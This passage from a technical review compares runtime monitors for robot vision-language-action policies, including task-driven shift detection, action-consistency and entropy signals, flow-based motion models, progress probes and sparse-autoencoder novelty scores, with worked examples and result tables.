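Zhu and colleagues describe two errors in the estimated risk at step 60. In a scene with changed lighting, the arm paused briefly during a grasp and the estimated risk was 51.6%, but the robot secured the object and finished at step 103. In a scene with a new background, nothing looked wrong and the estimated risk was 42.1%, but the arm barely moved between about steps 68 and 180, and the rollout ran out of time.

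Successful rollouts start finishing after step 60, while those that will fail keep running. The table compares the predictor's F1 with the F1 from raising an alarm on every rollout still running.

| Actions so far | Successes still running | Failures still running | F1, predictor | F1, alarm on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 751 | 649 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 90 | 598 | 649 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 120 | 226 | 649 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
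| 160 | 25 | 649 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 7 | 649 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The predictor's F1 climbs to 0.98, but much of the rise comes from the growing share of failures among the rollouts still running. By step 160, flagging every remaining rollout as a failure gives a higher F1 than the predictor does. ROC-AUC is also affected, because rollouts that succeed quickly drop out of the comparison. It is 0.850 at step 60, the last value in this series that covers the original group of rollouts, then rises to 0.924 at step 120 and falls to 0.840 at step 160, when only 25 successes are left.

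### Flagging only the shifts that hurt

Another way to connect novelty with failure is to change the definition of "out of distribution". Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, apply the term only to conditions that make the policy perform worse. Let C_D(π) be the policy's expected cost under the training conditions D, and C_D′(π) its expected cost under the new conditions D′. The new conditions are out of distribution if

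C_D′(π) > C_D(π).

If a grasping task assigns a cost of 0 to each success and 1 to each failure, the expected cost is the failure rate. A scene with a new tablecloth, however strange it looks, then counts as in-distribution if the failure rate doesn't change.

Their detector uses outcomes and doesn't need activations. Training first provides an upper bound U on the failure rate under familiar conditions, and this bound is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The robot then attempts the task in n new environments and fails in a share F of them. The detector flags the new conditions if

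F − √[ln(1/δ′) / (2n)] > U.

The square root allows for bad luck in a small number of trials. If the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, the chance of a flag is at most δ + δ′.

In one experiment, a simulated arm learned to grasp from 500 mugs, and U was 0.10 with δ = 0.01. Farid and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%, which leaves δ′ = 0.04. With five trials, the allowance for luck is 0.57, so the detector raises a flag only if at least four trials fail. With ten trials, at least six must fail. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector raised a flag after four trials in simulation and three on a real arm. Smaller increases in the failure rate take much longer to detect. If a shift doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, the average result would cross the threshold only after about 160 trials.

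The stricter definition can prevent false alarms. In a drone simulation, Farid and colleagues rearranged the obstacles in a way that left the policy's expected cost almost unchanged. Two standard novelty detectors, which rely on the confidence of the network's output, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the task-driven detectors also detected the effect of a strong fan. The policy's only input was a depth image, which doesn't show wind, so no detector reading the policy's activations could have recognised the wind directly.

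The guarantee requires that the training environments be independent draws from one distribution, and that the new ones be as well. Attempts made all day in one unfamiliar kitchen don't meet this condition if the engineer wants a conclusion about kitchens in general. The robot must also be able to measure the cost after each attempt. U comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a policy's expected cost using its training results and how far training moved it from a starting distribution chosen beforehand. In the grasping experiment, training adjusted only the distribution of a ten-number input and left the network's weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning of a VLA with billions of weights does not provide such a bound.

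A simpler substitute should work for a finished VLA. An engineer could run the frozen policy 500 times in new scenes of a familiar kind and add 0.07 to the observed failure rate. The result is, with 99% probability, an upper bound on the true failure rate in such scenes, by the same inequality that gives the allowance for luck.

The detector can also label new conditions safe, with a separate limit on errors. It outputs "unknown" when the evidence is too weak for either label, so a harmful shift can remain "unknown" for a long time without violating the guarantee.

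Most awkwardly, the detector can't raise a flag until the robot has failed. Farid and colleagues suggest that future versions use predicted costs instead, which would require a failure predictor that works in unfamiliar conditions. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2026) proposes estimating how likely a scientific model's input and prediction are together, for example in weather forecasting. A robot version might score an image jointly with the action the policy chose, so that a strange scene with a sensible response would look less alarming.

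### When nobody knows what a failure costs

There is a reasonable case for flagging everything unfamiliar, because even three or four trials in new conditions may be too many if a failure could break a glass or injure someone. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a household robot that recognises an object as unfamiliar and leaves it alone instead of dropping it.

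The argument becomes stronger when the cost of failure is uncertain. If a person who takes over always succeeds, handing over is worthwhile when

P(failure) × cost of failure > cost of handing over.

The robot failed in 51% of flagged scenes, so stepping in there is worthwhile if a failure is more than about twice as bad as a handover. In the unflagged shifted scenes, where it failed 21% of the time, a failure has to be nearly five times as bad. An operator who thinks a failure might be a hundred times as bad as a handover should step in even when the chance of failure is only a little over 1%. Few failure predictors could rule out a risk that small, especially for a new skill, where the probes trained on past failures did badly.

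Data from unfamiliar scenes can be useful even when the robot succeeds. Sinha and colleagues point out that a mature robot may fail very rarely even if its learned components often make mistakes, so saving data only after failures would discard much of what engineers need for retraining.

However, a robot that stops for every novelty may never get any work done. Sinha and colleagues note that every home differs from the laboratory, even in its clothes and pots and pans. They want monitors to account for the consequences of an error. For example, a drone that fails to recognise a distant bird is in less danger than one that misses a nearby tree. The two positions conflict mainly over when to interrupt the robot. Recording every unfamiliar scene takes few resources, so an engineer can record them all but require evidence that a failure is likely or would be damaging before stopping the arm.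 Where that evidence doesn't exist and the possible damage is serious, stopping for novelty alone is the safer choice.

### A hypothetical deployment

Suppose a robot attempts 10,000 tasks, 20% of them in shifted scenes, with the failure and detection rates that Zhu and colleagues measured for such scenes. In familiar scenes, the robot fails 5% of the time, and the detector wrongly flags 6.2% of tasks, whether or not the robot would fail at them. The robot hands every flagged task to a person. The 20% and 5% figures are invented.

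| | Tasks | Failures without handover | Handed over | Left to the robot | Failures among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scenes | 2,000 | 927 | 1,691 | 309 | 64 |
| Familiar scenes | 8,000 | 400 | 496 | 7,504 | 375 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,327 | 2,187 | 7,813 | 439 |

The failure rate of the tasks left to the robot falls from 13.3% to 5.6%, and people do 22% of the work. If the people always succeed, the handovers prevent 888 failures, or one for every 2.5 handovers. So a flag that predicts failure poorly can still be useful when shifted scenes are common and the robot fails in them much more often than in familiar ones.

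Better scene detection would add little in this example, because most of the remaining failures happen in familiar scenes, where the detector gives no useful warning. Even if a perfect detector handed over exactly the 2,000 shifted tasks, the robot would still fail in 5% of the rest.

The result depends heavily on the invented 5% failure rate in familiar scenes. If that rate were 43%, as it was for OpenVLA in Mahato and Ren's clean runs, the same handovers would lower the robot's overall failure rate only from 43.7% to 42.1%. The benefit also depends on the robot meeting the same mix of shifts as in the detector's training data.

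### Predicting success rates from feature distance

Measurements from real deployments could replace these assumptions, but no published study seems to link detector scores to failure rates in a robot's everyday use. The closest evidence comes from laboratory trials in *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The paper aimed to predict a policy's success rate under changed conditions without running the robot in them.

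The method, RoboART, starts with images from the beginning of familiar episodes. Imagen 3, Google's image generator, edits them to show a change such as red light or a rubbish bin on the table, and a Gemini model discards edits that don't match the request. RoboART then computes a novelty score for each of 100 edited images, using the average cosine distance from the policy's features for that image to the nearest features from familiar images. It sets the threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the policy's known failure rate, about 35% in these experiments. The prediction for each changed condition is

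success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold.

The threshold makes the share of images flagged as novel match the failure rate in familiar conditions, but those images don't necessarily come from the episodes that fail.

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART's predictions on a real arm with two diffusion policies for grasping, which were much smaller than VLAs and trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. The twelve changes to the scene involved lighting, the table's colour and height, objects that got in the way, and a person standing nearby. Each policy made at least 20 attempts under each change, more than 500 in total. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person close to the table made little difference. RoboART had correctly predicted that the table's height would matter far more than the person.

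Averaged over the 12 conditions, the predicted success rates were off by 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual rates were 0.8 and 0.7. An estimate from 20 trials is off by only about 0.09 on average, even at a true success rate of 50%, where the noise is greatest. Noise could therefore account for most of the first policy's error but only about half of the second's, so Majumdar and colleagues seem generous in considering an error of 0.19 to be roughly within the noise.

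They also replaced the edited images with real first images from the test episodes. The errors were 0.20 and 0.21, and the rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8. Each prediction used about 20 images instead of 100, which added noise. They call the remaining error the "anomaly-to-failure gap" and suggest also scoring images from later in each episode. No image-based score would detect that an object had become heavier if it looked the same.

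Rough predictions can still help engineers decide what data to collect. Majumdar and colleagues recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they predicted the worst performance, then retrained one policy on them. Its success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other lighting and background colours for which the team had collected no new data. Some of this gain might have come from adding varied data of any kind, which a comparison with randomly chosen conditions would help test.

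The formula would not work with every detector. For Zhu and colleagues' scene flags, it would predict success rates of 0% with moved cameras and 39% with changed layouts, but the actual rates were 22.5% and 72.5%. The researchers set their threshold to separate shifted scenes from familiar ones, so the flag rate need not match the failure rate.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes an alternative to feature distance that uses a world model, a network that generates video of what will happen next. The model generated a video from the first image of each attempt and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the task succeeded. For six policies on the same 90 sessions with real robots, the predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is an impressive result for comparing policies, but the correlation was calculated from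 only six averages and doesn't show how often the prediction for a single attempt was right. The method also requires the actions for the whole attempt, while RoboART needs only images from the start of the attempt.

If a robot in the field hands over every flagged task, its logs can't show whether it would have failed. To find out, engineers would have to let the robot continue a random sample of flagged tasks under supervision, where a failure would do little damage. They would also have to record the outcomes of unflagged tasks. With about 400 independent flagged tasks, they could estimate the failure rate of flagged scenes to within five percentage points.

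## Do internal activations work better than watching actions or asking another model?

Instead of using the policy's activations, a monitor can check the planned actions for signs of trouble, compare the robot's movements with a separate model of normal motion, or send the video to a vision-language model. The best signal has varied across tests with the policy, the task and the type of failure. All the tests below measure detection of failed rollouts or faulty steps, not unfamiliar scenes.

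### Disagreement between successive plans

On most of their real tasks, Seligmann and colleagues had π0.5 predict 20 actions, carry out the first ten, and then predict 20 more from a new image. The last ten actions of the old plan and the first ten of the new one cover the same moments, so a monitor can compare them. The two sets usually agree in a successful rollout and often diverge when the policy is failing.

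VLA-FAIL's second signal, action chunk consistency, measures this disagreement:

ŝ = (1/3) Σ_d (1/v_d) · (1/n) Σᵢ |old(i, d) − new(i, d)|.

Here d runs over the gripper's three position coordinates and i over the n overlapping actions. The divisor v_d is the range of positions that the new plan covers in direction d during the overlap. Suppose the two plans differ by 3 centimetres in every direction. If the new plan moves the gripper 30 centimetres in each direction, the score is 0.1. If it moves the gripper 2 centimetres, as when setting one block on another, the score is 1.5. A minimum value for v_d keeps the score from becoming very large when the arm is nearly still.

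Successful robots also change course sometimes, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score. Each new value is 90% of the previous one plus 10% of the latest disagreement. A single change of plan then has little effect, but a real problem takes longer to show. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a steady level, the smoothed score takes seven policy calls to get halfway there. The signal also requires overlapping plans, so it can't be computed for OpenVLA, which predicts one action at a time.

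STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced, compares each new batch of sampled plans with the previous batch where they overlap. This can cause a false alarm when the robot has a free choice, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. Half of the first batch might go left and half right, but once the arm has started left, the whole next batch goes left. The two batches then differ sharply although nothing is wrong. VLA-FAIL compares the new plan only with the one the robot was following, which also went left. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is why their simpler score beat STAC on nearly all their real tasks.

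### Spread among sampled plans

A monitor can also check how widely the sampled plans scatter at a single moment. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* introduced FIPER, a detector that does this using entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples spread over a set of bins.

Entropy measures a policy's uncertainty better than variance would. For example, suppose a policy samples 32 plans, each of which would put the gripper somewhere a second from now. In one scene, half the plans put it 10 centimetres to the left and half put it 10 centimetres to the right, because the robot has two good options. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is 1 bit. In another scene, the plans scatter evenly over 16 bins between those two points. The standard deviation falls to about 6 centimetres, while the entropy rises to 4 bits. The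 policy is less certain in the second scene, so ranking the scenes by entropy gives the correct order. FIPER adds up the entropy over every future action in the chunk.

Seligmann and colleagues also tested a third method, which adds noise to the policy's planned actions and measures how poorly the policy removes it. This method needs extra computation, while plain statistics of the commands, like those in VLA-Scope, need almost none.

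### Features and actions on the same rollouts

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either the feature distance or the action disagreement crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested each signal alone and the two combined on about 9,600 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy and on six real tasks. They report roughly 80 rollouts per real task, but the counts they list range from 62 to 235.

Each cell gives the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better), then the area under the penalized detection time curve (lower is better). The columns for real tasks are unweighted averages of the six results.

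| Signal | X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | X-VLA, real tasks | π0.5, real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Action chunk consistency | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.31 |
| Either of the two (VLA-FAIL) | 0.94 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.31 |
| Entropy of 32 plans | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.67 / 0.40 |
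| STAC with 32 plans | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| Noise removal, 32 samples | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.21 | 0.71 / 0.38 |

With X-VLA, the two parts of VLA-FAIL complement each other. Action consistency separates failures from successes more accurately, while the feature distance gives earlier warnings at the same precision. Combining them gives the best detection time with little loss of accuracy. With π0.5, the feature distance does worse on both measures, and adding it to action consistency does not help on average. On the real robot, adding it lowers the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.83 to 0.77.

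On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 failed in about 17% of rollouts and X-VLA in about 36%, so the chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve is lower for π0.5. Its lower scores therefore don't mean that its activations carry less information.

Results on single tasks vary more than the averages. When the task was to put red cubes in a drawer, the feature distance did better than action consistency with both X-VLA (0.90 and 0.19, against 0.83 and 0.33) and π0.5. Action consistency did clearly better when π0.5 stacked small wooden blocks (0.95 and 0.24, against 0.73 and 0.31) and when it worked in the toy kitchen (0.99 and 0.17, against 0.62 and 0.33).

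Seligmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the robot fails. In the block and kitchen tasks, and throughout LIBERO-Plus, the arm often made quick, jerky movements once the task started going wrong, so successive plans were inconsistent. The feature distance did better when the policy instead kept retrying the same action or fell back on a habitual movement that didn't suit the scene. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on watching rollouts, and counting failures by type would test it properly.

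STAC was nearly perfect for X-VLA in simulation but close to useless for the same model on most real tasks. Rollout length may have contributed to this gap. On the real robot, Seligmann and colleagues let every rollout run to the time limit, even after a success, so that the detectors could not identify failures by their greater length. They describe this precaution only for the real tasks. If successful rollouts ended early in LIBERO-Plus, the difference in length could have helped any of the signals.

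### Requiring both signals, or only one

FIPER also combines an observation signal with an action signal, but it demands both at once. Its observation signal applies random network distillation to the policy's own image features. At each policy call, it adds up the recent novelty scores and the recent entropies, and it raises an alarm only if

recent novelty > γ_O(t) and recent entropy > γ_A(t),

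where the two thresholds may change over time. The reasoning is that a policy can often cope with a strange scene, and that its plans may scatter for a moment in a perfectly good rollout. The two together are more suspicious. VLA-FAIL rests on the opposite concern, that each signal misses failures the other would catch.

Suppose two signals each catch 80% of failures, give false alarms in 10% of successes, and make mistakes independently of each other. Raising an alarm when either signal fires catches 96% of failures but gives false alarms in 19% of successes. Requiring both signals to fire lowers false alarms to 1% of successes but catches only 64% of failures.

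*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* compares the two rules on the same pair of scores, in three simulated and two real tasks. The policies were diffusion and flow-matching models trained for one task each, not VLAs. When both rules used constant thresholds, the joint rule caught 59% of failures with 13% false alarms, and the either-or rule caught 93% with 57% false alarms. With a more sensitive threshold that changed over time, the joint rule caught 92% of failures with 35% false alarms, but its alarms came later than the either-or rule's, after 30% of the time limit on average instead of 20%.

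Most failures in those tasks therefore involved both an unfamiliar observation and scattered plans, but that may not hold for a large policy. If a VLA confidently reached for the wrong object, FIPER's entropy score would stay low and the joint rule would not raise an alarm, however unfamiliar the scene was.

The either-or rule raises more false alarms than either signal alone. In the drawer task with π0.5, Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from 20 successful rollouts with a target of 5% false alarms. The actual rate was 12% for the feature distance, 25% for action consistency and 33% for the two combined. The combination caught 69% of failures, compared with 61% for the feature distance alone. Even in theory, combining two 5% thresholds this way guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays within 10%, whereas requiring both signals keeps the guarantee at 5%. *Failure Prediction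 at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends the either-or version where a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive, and that seems right if stopping the robot causes little disruption.

### Separate models of normal motion

Checks on planned actions can miss failures where the plan is sensible but the object slips or the arm doesn't do what the policy commanded. A separate model can detect these failures by learning how the robot and the objects normally move together and flagging motion that differs.

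Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, built one from successful demonstrations. A segmentation model, SAM2, outlines the relevant objects in each video frame, and software samples points inside the outlines. A normalizing flow, a network that can run in both directions, then turns the points' recent path x into a vector z. The robot's joint positions and the task enter as conditions c. The log-probability of the path is

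log p(x | c) = −½ ‖z − μ_task‖² + log |det ∂z/∂x| + constant,

and the anomaly score is its negative. The middle term is the one that Xu and colleagues left out of logpZO. The design of a normalizing flow makes it easy to compute.

Zhou and colleagues trained RC-NF on ten LIBERO tasks, then introduced three faults. The gripper stayed open when it should have closed, the object slipped out because its friction fell to zero, or the arm moved toward the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. They compared RC-NF with three vision-language models from 2025, which rated images from the rollout once a second on a scale from normal to strongly abnormal. The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing steps after the fault from normal steps.

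| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Xu and colleagues' flow-matching detector | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The general-purpose models detected an open gripper or a dropped object fairly well without any training on these tasks. They were no better than chance at detecting the wrong compartment, although that test covers only one task and newer models may well do better. RC-NF had an advantage because it was trained on demonstrations of the right movement for each instruction. When Zhou and colleagues stopped conditioning it on the task, its score on the wrong compartment dropped from 0.97 to 0.81. Without the robot's joint positions, its score on the open gripper fell to 0.63, because an object that hasn't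 been picked up looks normal by itself.

These scenes were familiar apart from the faults. RC-NF probably also needs demonstrations of each new task, because it assigns each task its own region of the space of z. None of the monitors in the comparison read a VLA's activations, so the result doesn't show whether RC-NF is better than monitors that do.

Slack or friction in the cables that drive a surgical robot's instruments can make the tip move differently from the command, so it helps to check the result against the command. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to judge whether the latest image is a likely result of the preceding images and commands. A frame can look ordinary by itself and still be the wrong result of the last few commands. Using the wrist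 camera, their detector caught 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms, on average about one second after onset. Averaged over four training runs, it caught 93.4% with 4.7% false alarms. The policies were small, single-task models, and the team deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures.

A detector can evidently predict many failures without recognising anything in the scene. Seligmann and colleagues tested RAPT, which predicts the arm's next position and gripper state from recent ones and has no camera input. Its average area under the precision-recall curve on their real tasks was 0.85 for X-VLA and 0.71 for π0.5, compared with 0.94 and 0.77 for VLA-FAIL. In the drawer task with π0.5, RAPT was more accurate than VLA-FAIL and detected failures sooner.

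### Reading progress from π0.5

A monitor can check whether the robot is making progress on its task instead of looking for something unusual. Some vision-language models do this from video. *Progress Probes P²* (October 2026) describes a way to read progress from π0.5's own activations.

The method averages the activations of one vision-language layer over all tokens to get a vector z, and fits a linear probe to predict the fraction of the task that remains:

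wᵀz + b ≈ 1 − t/T,

where t is the current step and T is the length of the demonstration. These labels require no human work and no failures. During a rollout, the monitor compares the estimate with a schedule based on μ, the average length of a successful demonstration:

score = (wᵀz + b) − (1 − t/μ).

If μ is 200 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 120. An estimate that 75% remains gives a score of 0.35, so the robot is well behind schedule. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score, which doesn't trigger an alarm.

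The simulated tests covered 600 rollouts, half of them failures, and used a π0.5 fine-tuned on VLABench and a probe trained on 300 successful trajectories from six tasks. The researchers compared the probe with Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from robot video. They ran Robometer as released and again after fine-tuning it on successes and failures from these tasks. The table gives the ROC-AUC for detecting failure, first over whole rollouts and then over single steps.

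| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Milliseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.026 |
| SAFE-MLP, trained with failures | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.12 |
| logpZO on π0.5's activations | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Entropy of sampled plans | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 1.1 |
| Robometer as released | 0.78 / 0.67 | – | 550 |
| Robometer after fine-tuning | 0.92 / 0.83 | – | 550 |

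Over whole rollouts, a linear probe with about two thousand weights, trained without any failures, did better than Robometer as released and nearly as well as the fine-tuned version. The probe also held up on new tasks, probably because robots show progress in similar ways across tasks, while logpZO dropped close to chance. SAFE-MLP, logpZO and the fine-tuned Robometer were all better than the probe at picking out the failed steps.

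Some of the probe's success may come simply from its score rising over time, which happens even if the estimate doesn't change. In the example above, any estimate of zero or more gives a score of at least 0.5 by step 300. Comparing the probe with a detector that uses only elapsed time would show how much the activations add.

Robot training seems to make task progress easier to read from a model's activations. The same kind of probe explained 83% of the variation in progress from π0.5's activations, compared with 69% for PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is built on, and 76% for the fine-tuned Robometer. *Progress Probes P²* attributes this to learning to predict actions. But π0.5 had also trained on 5,000 trajectories from VLABench, while PaliGemma had not seen the tasks, so familiarity may explain part of the gap between them. Either way, fine-tuning can preserve or even strengthen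 information about how the task is going, although some earlier experiments suggested that it blurs visual detail.

On a real Franka arm, the probe's results depended heavily on the task. The researchers collected 20 rollouts for each of six tasks and scored single steps. On stacking blocks, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.87, against 0.63 for the fine-tuned Robometer. On moving an open bag of sweets, the probe scored 0.92 and Robometer 0.95. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Robometer scored 0.53. A few spilled beans take up little of the image and may barely change an average over all tokens.

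*Progress Probes P²* reports an average of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of any monitor, and 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer. However, a plain average of the six task results gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.70 for Robometer, and puts logpZO first with 0.76. In the test on new tasks, the reported averages match the task results, and the probe leads with 0.81 against 0.69 for logpZO. Oddly, the probe scored 0.84 on the coffee beans when that task was missing from its training data. With only 20 rollouts per task, such swings are a reason not to put much weight on small differences.

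### What each monitor costs to run

VLA-FAIL adds little delay. On an NVIDIA RTX 5090, a call to X-VLA took 136 milliseconds without the monitor and 139 with it (2.2% more). For π0.5, the time rose from 77 to 78 milliseconds (1.3%). Comparing two existing plans takes almost no computation, and the extra pass for the feature distance runs while the policy computes its actions.

Methods that sample many plans need much more computation, mostly to produce the plans. Seligmann and colleagues could not run the entropy score, STAC or the noise-removal method in real time with 32 samples, so they applied them to recorded rollouts. The 1.1 milliseconds for entropy in the table above presumably excludes the time needed to produce the plans.

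Using a separate model adds processing. RC-NF responds within 100 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, but it needs SAM2 to track the objects, and in the real-world tests it also needed Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around them in the first frame. Robometer takes more than half a second per call on an RTX A6000. At π0.5's rate of 50 commands a second, the arm would carry out about 27 commands in that time. This delay hardly matters for a robot that has been stuck for a minute, but it could be too long if the gripper is about to knock over a glass.

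### Matching the signal to the failure

Only a signal that uses the first image can warn of a changed scene before the arm moves. Zhu and colleagues' scene classifier showed that activations do this well, though such a warning doesn't indicate whether the task will fail. Action consistency needs at least two plans. The progress probe has nothing to compare at the start, and with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the failures in the first quarter of an episode. The entropy of sampled plans is available immediately, but a policy can plan confidently in a scene it has never seen.

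Action consistency detects jerky motion most easily. It is also the simplest signal to add, because the policy has already computed both plans and the monitor needs no access to the policy's layers or training data. Its main drawback is the delay from smoothing. Seligmann and colleagues show cases in which the feature distance triggered the alarm first.

An action check can miss endless retries, because each new attempt may follow smoothly from the last. The feature distance did better on such failures in Seligmann and colleagues' tests. A progress estimate should also work well on them, since time passes while the remaining share of the task stays the same. A simple time limit would catch them too, but later.

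Confident wrong actions are the hardest to detect. If the arm smoothly carries the wrong object along a familiar path, the plans agree and the activations may look ordinary. A progress probe could also miss the error, because a neatly executed wrong task may look like steady progress. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model for these cases, but the ones Zhou and colleagues tested could not distinguish the wrong compartment from the right one. RC-NF could, after training on 50 demonstrations of the right movement. Its training and test scenes shared the same camera view, so it is unknown whether it could still do so after the camera had been moved.

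## Can a detector say what is unfamiliar about the scene?

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the cause, because the operator then knows what to fix. They might need to straighten a knocked camera, or just clear a strange object off the table. Most of the detectors covered so far return a single number, which can't distinguish these cases.

### Seven fixed categories

Zhu and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify the kind of shift. It uses the same averaged image and instruction tokens as their scene detector, but they trained it only on shifted scenes, each labelled with one of the seven kinds in LIBERO-Plus. On held-out tasks, it correctly classified 91% of the 1,400 shifted scenes, compared with 14% for guessing. Its accuracy was 100% for rewritten instructions and 97% for moved cameras, and lowest for lighting (83.5%) and layout (84.5%).

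The type classifier scored higher on changed layouts than the scene detector, which flagged only 61% of them. The classifier's task is easier because it has to tell a changed layout from six other kinds of shift, not from an ordinary scene. Zhu and colleagues also scored it on every shifted scene, including the 216 that the scene detector missed. The complete system would not name the type of shift in those 216 scenes.

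The classifier computes a score ℓ_c for each kind of shift c, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the largest:

q_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ).

The seven probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". It would have to label smoke in front of the lens as one of the seven categories. "Sensor noise" would be a helpful label, but the classifier might just as easily output "lighting". An ordinary scene that the detector flags by mistake also gets one of the seven labels, and a scene with both a moved camera and a new tablecloth gets only one.

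Rejecting labels with a low probability is only a partial remedy, because a stranger scene can get a more confident label. If the score for a moved camera is 2 and the other six scores are 0, the moved-camera label has a probability of 55%. The scores are linear in the classifier's input, so if we ignore the constant terms, an input twice as far out in the same direction has a moved-camera score of 4 and a probability of 90%.

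### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of shifts. A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The autoencoder addresses this by learning a large set of directions, called features, and rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features. Robotics researchers took the method from work on language models such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

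An encoder first computes a strength aᵢ for every feature i, setting negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation x from the features' directions uᵢ and a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the directions are u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and u₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3u₁ + 4u₂ and 5u₃ reconstruct the activation exactly, but their penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the version with one feature. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

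After training the autoencoder on familiar data, we can detect something new by a large reconstruction error or an unusual set of active features. Suppose the third number in the activations was always zero in training, but a new scene produces (3, 4, 2). None of the three directions can reproduce the 2, so the squared error is 4. If u₁ and u₃ were never active together in training, the activation 2u₁ + 5u₃ = (5, 4) has an unusual set of active features, even though the autoencoder reconstructs it without error.

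### Reconstruction error on a small robot policy

Ville Kuosmanen's open-source toolkit, *Physical AI Interpretability*, uses a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar scenes for ACT, a much smaller policy than most VLAs, with 80 million parameters according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The published autoencoder, described in *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE) Model* (2024), serves a single task, dropping a footbag into a dice tower. It has 12,320 features for 77 tokens of 128 numbers each.

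According to the documentation of the *src.ood package*, the user runs the detector on a separate validation dataset and fits a bell curve to the errors. The detector then flags any frame whose error is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the errors follow a bell curve, it will flag about 0.6% of ordinary frames, or roughly two in a 300-frame rollout. The toolkit includes a demonstration script, but its documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

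In larger policies, ordinary variation also raises the reconstruction error. Ahmed and colleagues fitted an autoencoder to the action expert of π0.5, and the share of variance it failed to reconstruct rose from 19% to 25% on new object layouts of the same kind. A threshold would have to allow for increases like this. The size of the error doesn't show whether the robot is likely to fail. Jin and colleagues found that OpenVLA can fail when given near-perfect reconstructions of its activations, while π0.5 tolerates larger errors.

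### Which features are active

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the other signal on image classifiers trained on ImageNet rather than on robot policies. They fitted an autoencoder to each of several layers and recorded the average feature strengths for every object class. To score a new image, they computed the cosine similarity at each layer between its feature strengths and the average for the class the network predicted, then averaged these similarities over the layers. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

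On a vision transformer, the method had an average ROC-AUC of 0.92 over eight collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.89 for the best of seven other methods. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it also accepted 26% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 34% for the best competing method. On ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it was practically tied with the best competing method.

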